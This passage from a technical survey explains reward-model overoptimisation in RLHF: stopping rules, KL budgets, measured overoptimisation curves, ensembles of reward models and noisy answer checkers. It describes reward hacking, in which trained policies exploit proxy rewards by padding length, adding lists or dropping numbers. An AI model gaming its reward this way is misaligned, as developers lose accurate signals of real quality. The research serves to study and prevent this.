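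The stopping rule follows from the same picture. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the path climbs at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, its angle to the true reward is at most φ + θ. The true reward is certain to rise as long as this sum is below 90 degrees, which is the same as saying that cos φ is greater than sin θ. Training should therefore stop at the first step where

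(Ĵ(πᵢ₊₁) − Ĵ(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R̂‖.

The left-hand side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance between the two occupancy measures, ηᵢ and ηᵢ₊₁. On the right, ‖R̂‖ is the length of the proxy reward after removing any part that affects all policies equally. In words, stop when the proxy reward is rising too slowly for the distance the policy is moving. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

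In the three-response case, the angle between the rewards is 10.4 degrees and the threshold on the right-hand side is 0.141. The proxy gains 0.779 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.071 on the second, so the rule stops training at the turn. If the developer wrongly believed that the angle was at most 5 degrees, the threshold would be 0.068, so training would continue to B and the true reward would fall.

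Karwowski and colleagues prove that, along a given path, the stopping rule is the best choice for maximising the true reward in the worst case. The proof assumes that the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps decreasing, as it does on the steepest path. Without that condition, the rule still prevents a fall in the true reward but may stop at a poor point.

They also derive an objective for finding the best worst-case policy anywhere in the polytope. It rewards the part of the occupancy measure in the proxy's direction and penalises the perpendicular part, with a weight that grows with tan θ. This objective has much the same form as the worst-case bound for correlated proxies in the previous section.

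### What the stopping rule costs

To measure how often true reward falls, the researchers generated random pairs of rewards and random environments, including grids, trees and cliff-edge walks. They mixed each pair in different proportions to make ten proxies at varying distances from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy with a steadily weaker entropy bonus or a similar restraint. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and later fell. Their stopping rule prevented every fall, but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

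The 19.3% figure counts every fall in true reward, however slight, and many of the proxies were far from the true reward, so it doesn't estimate how often small errors cause harm. It does help explain why the rule can lose true reward, because in about four out of five cases there was no fall to prevent. The rule has to stop at the same point whichever reward within the angle θ of the proxy is the true one, even if it is the proxy itself. In the three-response example, if the proxy were exactly right, stopping at the turn would give up 0.047 of true reward with no benefit.

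The rule would be difficult to use on a language model. The angle it relies on gives every possible response equal weight, so a reward model that is accurate on readable text but erratic on gibberish could be almost at right angles to the true reward. The developer must also know θ in advance. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the method and amount of data used to learn the reward, or from an expensive but accurate evaluation such as expert judgement. If the estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

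### Measured curves

For language models, most of the evidence about when to stop comes from experiments in which a large reward model stands in for human judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

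Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling,
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. The same reinforcement-learning formula later turned out to fit DPO-style training without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

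The table, calculated from these formulas, shows how much of the peak gain remains when optimisation stops at a given multiple of the best KL divergence. The constants α and β cancel out of the calculation.

| KL at stopping, relative to the best | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 75% | 85% |
| one half | 91% | 95% |
| twice | 83% | 92% |
| four times | 0% | 61% |

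A developer who misjudges the best KL divergence by a factor of two therefore loses less than a fifth of the gain, and loses less by stopping too soon than by stopping too late. These figures describe the average score and do not cover rare, very harmful outputs.

The constants changed smoothly as the proxy reward model grew. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly the same and β fell, so the peak came later and was higher. There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same test loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. So on average, a slightly better reward model gave a slightly better result, with no sign of a jump. However, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

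Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, it did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected the gold score much as early stopping would. The smoothness that the penalty gives the optimal policy brought no measurable further benefit in these experiments. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

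A KL budget set for one method also doesn't carry over to another. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same gain in gold score, partly because KL divergence counts changes that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at nearly the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although the comparison covered only these two sizes.

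A developer can also pause optimisation, collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, train a new reward model and then resume. If the fitted curve's constants stay the same and the distances from successive rounds add up to d, splitting the run into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd · ln k. At the distance that would be best for a single round, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but didn't test it, and it must fail for very large k because each round would be too short for the fitted curve to apply.

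### How much optimisation the data can support

The fitted constants have to be measured again for every dataset. The √(ln M) limit that Aouad and colleagues derive for M comparisons, described earlier, instead depends directly on the amount of data. Its full form also includes the KL budget, K. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the possible responses relevant. Whatever the training method, the gain in true reward over the starting policy is at most

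σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The limit from K comes from applying the previous section's bound on sub-Gaussian quantities to the reward itself. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy has learned nothing about any others. About 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt, and the best of n independent normal rewards is on average at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. With well-chosen comparisons, the achievable gain grows like √min(ln M, K).

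They advise setting K close to ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the data, while a larger one cannot raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. With 300,000 comparisons, the recommended budget is 12.6 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt and 5.7 nats if one in a thousand is. Since p is a stylised quantity that a developer can't readily measure, the advice is more useful for adjusting a budget than for choosing one. A developer with ten times as many comparisons can raise the budget by about 2.3 nats, whatever the value of p.

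The theorem puts an upper limit on the expected true reward but doesn't predict that more optimisation will lower it. The proxy in its proof is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the comparisons, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward. The falls in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from reward models that are worse than this estimate, for example because they are overconfident about unusual responses.

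The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data came from 1,000 prompts, each with 300 pairs of responses, and the researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They optimised responses against each proxy on 128 new prompts, both by best-of-N sampling, with N up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and by reweighting the same samples as a KL penalty would. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any strength of optimisation.

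The height of this peak fitted √(ln M) with an R² between 0.947 and 0.992 across the ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method. Using ln M without the square root fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The results are strong evidence that additional comparisons bring slowly diminishing gains, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. They don't show whether the best KL budget follows ln(pM), and the researchers did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

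### Stopping without seeing the true reward

In all these experiments, the researchers found the peak by looking at the gold score. A developer needs a substitute for this score, but not at every training step. Since the peak is fairly flat, it may be enough to have experts or a stronger model accurately evaluate occasional samples. For best-of-N sampling, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses a single batch of responses with both proxy and true scores to calculate the N at which the average true reward stops rising.

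HedgeTune relies on a theorem that, as N grows, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The paper states this for any bounded true reward, but the theorem needs a further condition. Suppose a response is good if its proxy score is between the 40th and 60th percentiles or in the top 1%, and bad otherwise. The chance that the selected response is good is 21% at N = 1, 22% at N = 2, 9% at N = 8 and 63% at N = 100. The theorem does hold if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Without that condition, a fall in true reward does not prove that N has passed its best value.

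A simple way to decide when to stop a training run is to score each checkpoint on a held-out evaluation and stop when the scores decline. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that stops after two consecutive falls and keeps the best checkpoint. In a simulated computing cluster, the rule caught 99% of the overoptimising runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point wrongly stopped about 65% of healthy runs. Waiting for the training loss to level off caught only 38% of the overoptimising runs, because the loss levels off in healthy runs too.

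The simulation made the task fairly easy because healthy runs kept improving to the end, while bad ones peaked once and then declined. If a real run plateaus and its scores vary only by chance, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order, so the rule will soon stop the run. That does little harm if the plateau is permanent, but it could end a run that has stalled on mediocre outputs and would later have improved. Zhang and colleagues also treat the evaluation as the measure of real quality. If the evaluation shares the reward model's mistakes, its scores will keep rising along with the proxy.

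The choice of evaluation matters even when the correct answers are known. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately bad reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the responses grew until they reached the length limit and no longer included an answer. The study also tracked a true reward during training, which gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. This reward stayed close to zero throughout because the model had been guessing at about chance level, so its right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out, and giving no answer also scored zero. Calculated from the final test results, it fell only from 0.10 to 0.03. A developer using it to decide when to stop would have seen no clear peak, even though the share of responses containing an answer fell from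 90% to 11%.

Other methods check for signs of exploitation without measuring the true reward. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compare the policy's responses with those of the model before reward training, using the reward model's internal representation of each response. They count a response as an outlier if it is so far from the earlier model's responses that fewer than 1% of those should be as distant. A rising share of outliers is a signal to stop training. In their experiments, exploitative responses consistently appeared as outliers. But this method can't detect a policy that exploits an overrated response if that response was already common before reward training. It may also count a new response as an outlier because it is better than the earlier ones.

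Reading the outputs can also reveal a change, especially across checkpoints. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a single response may look fluent even when comparing early and late responses exposes a shortcut. It describes an AI agent that searches training logs for the step where the shortcut began, checking widely spaced checkpoints first and then closer ones.

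*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict that step before the main run starts. It learns how reward hacking develops in a few reference runs and simulates how it would develop under a new training recipe. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the reward. A developer making a safety decision would want to stop well before half of the outputs were bad. The method also requires a way to recognise hacking in the reference runs. *Countdown-Code* (2026) concludes that several other remedies, such as penalties for detected hacking, also need some access to the true reward or to whether the model is hacking. These remedies differ in how much access they need and when.

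## Do ensembles of reward models reduce the sensitivity?

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models that are trained with small differences, such as the random seed, and that all score every response. If a response exploits a mistake in only one model, the others will probably score it lower, and the disagreement is a reason to distrust the high score. Developers can train an ensemble with only preference data, without access to the true reward.

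Combining several reward models can prevent a small error from switching the best policy to a different answer. In the two-answer example (true rewards of 1.00 for A and 0.99 for B), overrating B by 0.02 switched the best policy to B. If only one of five models makes this mistake and the developer averages their scores, the error on B shrinks to 0.004 and the best policy still chooses A. The policy is as sensitive to the combined reward as before, and would still switch abruptly where the two scores tie. The ensemble helps by making the error smaller, which happens only if the models make different mistakes.

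### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

- The *mean* rule averages the scores.
- The *worst-case* rule takes the lowest score.
- The *uncertainty-weighted* rule takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the price of disagreement.

Suppose three reward models score a response 2, 2 and 8. The mean is 4 and the minimum is 2. The scores differ from the mean by −2, −2 and 4, so the variance is (4 + 4 + 16)/3 = 8, and with λ = 0.1 the uncertainty-weighted score is 4 − 0.1 × 8 = 3.2. If all three models give a second response a score of 3, the worst-case rule ranks the second response higher, while the mean rule ranks the first higher. The uncertainty-weighted rule also ranks the first higher as long as λ is below 0.125.

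Under the worst-case rule, a single model that overrates a response doesn't change its score, but a single model that underrates it lowers the score by the full error. If one of five models underrates answer A by 0.02, A's score falls to 0.98 and the best policy switches to B. Under the mean rule, A would score 0.996 and remain the best answer.

Under the uncertainty-weighted rule, a higher score from one model can lower the combined score. If the third model's score rises from 8 to 20, the mean doubles to 8 but the variance grows to 72. The combined score then falls from 3.2 to 0.8, below every individual score.

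The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules also need the models' scores to share a common zero, which training on comparisons does not set. If one model's scores are all 5 points higher than the others', the minimum will rarely come from that model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small penalty to each reward model's training that pulls the sum of the two scores in every comparison towards zero.

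### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who chooses how much weight each model's score receives and wants the weighted average to be as low as possible. The adversary pays β times the KL divergence between the chosen weights and equal weights. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

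−β · ln( average of exp(−r/β) ),

where the average runs over the models' scores r. For scores of 2, 2 and 8 with β = 1, the adversary puts 99.9% of the weight on the two low scores. The weighted average is then 2.007 and the payment is 0.397, which gives a combined score of 2.40.

As β grows, unequal weights become too expensive and the formula approaches the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula approaches the minimum. In between, it equals

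mean − variance/(2β) + further terms,

where the further terms depend on features such as the skewness of the scores. Dropping them gives the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β), which is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. For scores of 2, 2 and 8, the results are:

| β | Full formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.63 | 3.60 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 0 |
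| 0.1 | 2.04 | −36 |

The shortened formula works well when β is large compared with the spread of the scores, but its result falls far below the lowest score when β is small. Hahami and colleagues note this flaw but recommend the shortened formula as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the further terms. With five models, even the estimate of the variance has a typical relative error of about 71%.

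For simplicity, they set the adversary's β equal to the weight of the KL penalty in training, though they note that the two need not match. Coste and colleagues combined their ensembles with a KL weight of 0.01. Setting β to that weight would make λ equal 50, far above the values of 0.1 and 0.5 they report using.

Uncertainty about the reward is not in itself a reason to penalise disagreement between reward models. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian treatment of an uncertain reward, with no adversary, leads to the same formula without the two minus signs. With β = 1, scores of 2, 2 and 8 then combine to 6.91, so disagreement raises the combined score above the mean of 4. A developer who lowers the score for disagreement is making a separate decision to guard against exploitation.

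### Tests with a simulated human judge

To test the rules, Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model as the judge, as Gao and colleagues had done. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, differing only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. The researchers ran the experiments with clean labels and again with 25% of the labels reversed, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

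In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels, and by about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean rule overoptimised when the labels were noisy.

With PPO and no KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance. The ensemble therefore allowed a KL penalty 20 times weaker, but this also makes the limit on how far a uniform error can move the policy, ε/(2β), 20 times higher. Any error that the ensemble fails to remove can then have a larger effect on behaviour.

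Disagreement among the models also grew during PPO training. With noisy labels, their variance rose about 2.5 times under the mean rule but only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. This is consistent with the mean rule letting the policy move towards responses that some models overrate. Ensembles of four and five models performed similarly in most cases, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

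The main PPO results average three training runs, and most of the other PPO figures come from a single run. The design also favours ensembles, because the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results. The labels therefore contained random reversals but no systematic errors. Human annotators may share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, which every member of an ensemble can then learn.

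### Changing the pretraining seed

Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from human annotators and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding helpful dialogues and writing factually accurate summaries.

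On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points for any task and size. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones for more than half of the prompts in both summarisation and dialogue. Some of the alternatives may have been equally good, so this figure measures how much behaviour changed, not how much quality was lost.

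The researchers compared ensembles of five reward models that differed in the pretraining seed with ensembles that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. In one test, they used 3-billion-parameter models for best-of-N summarisation and averaged the scores within each ensemble. A larger T5 model judged the selected summaries better than those of the original policy in 90% of cases with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% with a single reward model. Ensembles also did significantly better than single models when PaLM 2 was the judge. PaLM 2's ratings showed a significant advantage for different pretraining seeds over different fine-tuning seeds in best-of-N summarisation but not in dialogue.

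With PPO, the score given by the larger T5 judge sometimes fell as the proxy reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds, where it occurred only at the smallest model size. Scoring with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the same preferences, revealed more such falls, which suggests that the T5 judge shared some of the reward models' errors.

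Unlike Coste and colleagues, they found the worst-case rule inferior overall, while the mean was usually the best or close to it. The reward models in both studies are tiny by current standards. Differences between models with different pretraining seeds persisted as size increased from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

### Mistakes that every model makes

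Eisenstein and colleagues also found several kinds of reward hacking that no ensemble prevented, because every member rewarded the same flaw. In the dialogue preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After PPO training with an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. Training for factual accuracy made the policy write shorter summaries and leave out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors.

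Their explanation is that the policy moves far outside the training data, where the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For example, the preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, but much shorter than those the trained policy wrote. Every model can learn the slight preference for length, but no comparison in the data shows when a summary is too long.

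Choosing models from different developers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school-level mathematics, using the average judgement of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families as the reward. The averaged reward was noticeably smoother than a single judge's. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model being trained, so only three provided an outside check.

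### How well disagreement predicts error

In an earlier study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) had already cast doubt on disagreement as a warning sign. They trained a reward model on a large set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on some of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions, so they could measure each ensemble's error exactly. All members started from the same pretrained model, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but each had a new random output layer and saw a different random half of the data.

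The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. In a separate test with human labels, using disagreement to choose which comparisons to learn from was not significantly better than choosing them at random.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and later results from Eisenstein and colleagues support this. The correlation was still rising at 42 members, and Gleave and Irving thought ensembles of thousands might be good enough. They tested only summarisation, so disagreement may be more informative for other tasks.

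Some methods rely heavily on disagreement to reveal reward errors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) gives less weight to rewards where an ensemble's value estimates or simulated human annotators disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in small grid worlds, but explicitly assumes that the amount of disagreement limits the expected reward error. A mistake shared by all the models and annotators violates this assumption because it causes no disagreement.

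### The arithmetic of shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive formulas for what averaging removes. Suppose each model's error on a response is the sum of a shared part c, which is the same for every model, and an individual part u, which is independent of the others. With J models,

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) · Var(u),

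where disagreement is the variance among the models' scores for the response. Adding models shrinks the contribution of u but leaves c untouched. Disagreement depends only on u. If u is large and c is small, the models can disagree strongly while their mean is accurate. If c is large and u is small, they agree on a wrong score.

No calculation based only on the models' scores can detect an error that all the models share. Suppose every model scores lists one point higher than equally good answers in prose. The scores would be the same if lists really were worth one point more. Developers need outside evidence, such as a reliable human assessment or a check of the final answer, to distinguish the two cases.

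Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding models. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of two models, J models reduce the variance of the error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8.

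This number may be too low, because the audit measured errors against another model's scores. Random noise in those scores enters every measured error and looks like a shared mistake. Afrin and Shihab show that using two reference scores with independent errors removes this distortion. But such references are hard to find for open-ended text. Two candidate references from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

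For best-of-N sampling, they prove a limit much like the earlier one for sub-Gaussian errors. If v is the variance parameter of the mean score's error (σ² in the earlier notation), selection raises the expected overrating of the chosen response by at most

√(2v · ln N).

The expected loss of true reward, compared with the best of the N responses, is at most twice this amount. The table gives the limit on overrating for N = 64 when each model's error has a scale of 0.1.

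| Number of models | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.21 |

If the models' errors are independent, an ensemble of four halves the limit. At the higher correlation, four models lower it by only 18%, and even a very large ensemble can't lower it by more than about 25%.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They prove, under what they call mild assumptions, that averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the trained policy's reward and the ideal at a rate of 1/√n, so quadrupling the ensemble would halve it. This can happen only if the models' errors average out. If the models share an error, a larger ensemble brings the policy closer to the optimum for a wrong reward.

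Afrin and Shihab also compared rules for combining scores on school-level mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. A very weak model, which solved 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models scored them. On the 120 test problems, the mean rule selected a correct answer 10% of the time, about 3 percentage points more than the average single reward model. A perfect judge would have done so 37% of the time. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules each got one more problem right than the mean rule, which is far too small a difference to rank the three rules.

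The researchers tried to certify the result with a variant of their bound, but the bound was uninformative because they had only 80 pairs of answers for estimating the shared error. They calculate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs. Each pair needs trustworthy reference scores, so this is a serious obstacle for any developer who wants a guarantee.

### Cheaper ensembles

Pretraining several language models to get different reward models takes a lot of compute, and even an ordinary ensemble has to run every member on every response. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes several copies of a single pretrained model, using different settings and data orders, and averages their weights to produce one reward model. Averaging often works for copies that share a pretrained model. In summarisation, a policy trained with the averaged reward model had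 a win rate of 79.4% against one trained with a single reward model. Averaging more copies delayed the eventual collapse in quality.

The method depends on a shared pretrained model, so it cannot use the differences between pretraining seeds that helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. It also produces only one score, so it provides no measure of disagreement.

*WARM* also reports that averaging models' scores, as opposed to their weights, does not improve robustness to label noise, but Coste and colleagues saw the largest gains from ensembles when labels were noisy. Both findings could be true, because models trained on the same wrong labels can learn the same mistakes and still differ on new responses, where an ensemble can help.

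Another way to save computation is to share most of the network. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one 1.3-billion-parameter network three output layers and used the lowest of the three scores. In PPO training judged by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this worked about as well as three separate reward models and used less memory and time. With three runs per method, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The three output layers also use the same internal features, so a mistake in those features is likely to affect all three scores.

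Ensembles seem to work better when their members are more independent. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, small trainable additions inside a shared network, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in the output layer. Like weight averaging, both methods reduce the computation an ensemble needs, but the members still share the mistakes of one pretrained model.

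### Can earlier caution make an ensemble easier to exploit?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that it can. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on a fixed set of preferences at three levels of caution, with a penalty weight β of 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38. They then trained each version on mathematics problems, using the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward.

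The researchers measured reward hacking by adding up how much the proxy reward's relative growth exceeded that of accuracy over the run. As β increased, this total rose from 31.1 to 43.0 and then 145.8, and the reward models' average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09. They argue that cautious training makes the policy's outputs less varied, and that further training then exploits the reward models' mistakes more quickly.

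The evidence for this is weak. The study reports one run for each value of β, and three unrelated numbers would appear in increasing order one time in six. The penalty in the second stage also depended on β, so the runs differed in more than their earlier training. The three policies had almost identical entropy before the second stage, at 0.81–0.82. The proof in the appendix shows that entropy rises with β, but the proposition it is meant to prove states the opposite.

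The measure of hacking is also unreliable. In the run with the lowest β, the gap between the two growth rates fell to about −3 million. The calculation divides accuracy by its initial value plus a tiny constant, so a gap this large probably means the initial accuracy was zero. The total ignores all negative gaps, which makes the three runs hard to compare. The caution in this experiment came from DPO, and the ensemble used the plain mean, so the result is not evidence against the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rules.

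## How much error can automatic answer checkers make before training fails?

An automatic answer checker, or verifier, gives a score of 1 or 0, unlike a reward model, which gives graded scores. A *false positive* rewards a wrong answer, for example when a faulty program passes an incomplete set of tests. A *false negative* gives a correct answer no reward, for example when a checker that compares text rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". A single mistake of either kind makes the uniform error (the largest error on any answer) 1, so guarantees that require a small uniform error don't help. Training can still work despite frequent mistakes if they fall on answers at random.

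### The threshold for random mistakes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a verifier that accepts every right answer with one fixed probability and every wrong answer with another, whatever the answer looks like. The outcome of training depends on the difference between them,

J = (rate of accepting right answers) − (rate of accepting wrong answers),

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that tosses a coin has J = 0. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones has J = 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75.

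The analysis concerns GRPO. Suppose half of the model's answers to a prompt are right. With this verifier, the average reward is 0.525. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation σ, here 0.499. A right answer therefore receives (0.90 − 0.525)/0.499 = +0.75 on average, and a wrong one receives (0.15 − 0.525)/0.499 = −0.75. The average push towards right answers is the difference between these two numbers. The 0.525 cancels, which leaves

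J/σ = 0.75/0.499 ≈ 1.5,

compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. The formula J/σ holds for any share of right answers. When the training steps are small, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Since every other factor is positive, the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, their share has no tendency to rise or fall, and if J is negative, they take over.

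Above the threshold, random mistakes slow training but do not change where it ends. The slowdown varies during training. With the 0.90 and 0.15 verifier, learning is about 75% as fast as with a perfect one when half the answers are wrong, but only 24% as fast when 1% are wrong. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks towards zero as nearly all answers become right, which strengthens the push towards right answers. False negatives prevent this by keeping σ large.

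The threshold is another point where right and wrong answers tie and the best policy changes abruptly. Let J be the rate of accepting right answers minus the rate of accepting wrong ones. An answer's average reward is then the rate of accepting wrong answers plus J times its true reward, so random mistakes only shift and rescale the true reward. The best policy stays the same while J is positive and reverses when J falls below zero. Flipping each mark with probability f gives J = 1 − 2f, so in theory the best policy stays the same at any rate of random flips below 50%.

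### What a KL penalty changes

Rad and colleagues show that, under a KL penalty, training settles at a single share of wrong answers instead of driving the policy to either extreme. This share is below the reference policy's when J is positive and above it when J is negative, and it changes smoothly as J passes through zero.

The closed-form optimum from the earlier section on KL penalties shows roughly how large the effect is, ignoring GRPO's division by σ. Random mistakes shrink the average reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to J, so the optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(J/β) instead of exp(1/β). Suppose the reference policy is right 10% of the time and β is 0.2. The final accuracy is then 94% with a perfect verifier, 83% at J = 0.75, 10% at J = 0 and 6% at J = −0.1. The change around J = 0 is much sharper at β = 0.001, where moving J from −0.005 to 0.005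 raises the accuracy from less than 0.1% to 94%.

With a KL penalty, noise therefore lowers the final accuracy as well as the speed of training, and training for longer does not recover the lost accuracy. Rad and colleagues ran their experiments without a penalty, so they did not test this part of the theory.

### Experiments with random mistakes

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 10,239 Python problems, with unit tests as the true verifier and mistakes added at fixed rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The table gives the share of 594 new problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

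| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The reversal appears where the theory predicts it. The evidence that noise changes only the speed of learning is weaker, because the noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one when training stopped.

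The formula J/σ may explain why the two verifiers with J = 0.3 gave different results. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, σ is 0.19 if the verifier makes only false negatives and 0.44 if it makes only false positives. The push towards right answers is therefore more than twice as strong with the false negatives. False positives do more harm to a model that starts out mostly wrong, although the order reverses once most of its answers are right.

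Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. Each time a prompt came up, they inverted the test results for its whole group of responses with a fixed probability, the noise rate. Without noise, the average score on 90 validation problems was 89.0%. The score stayed within 1 percentage point of this at noise rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

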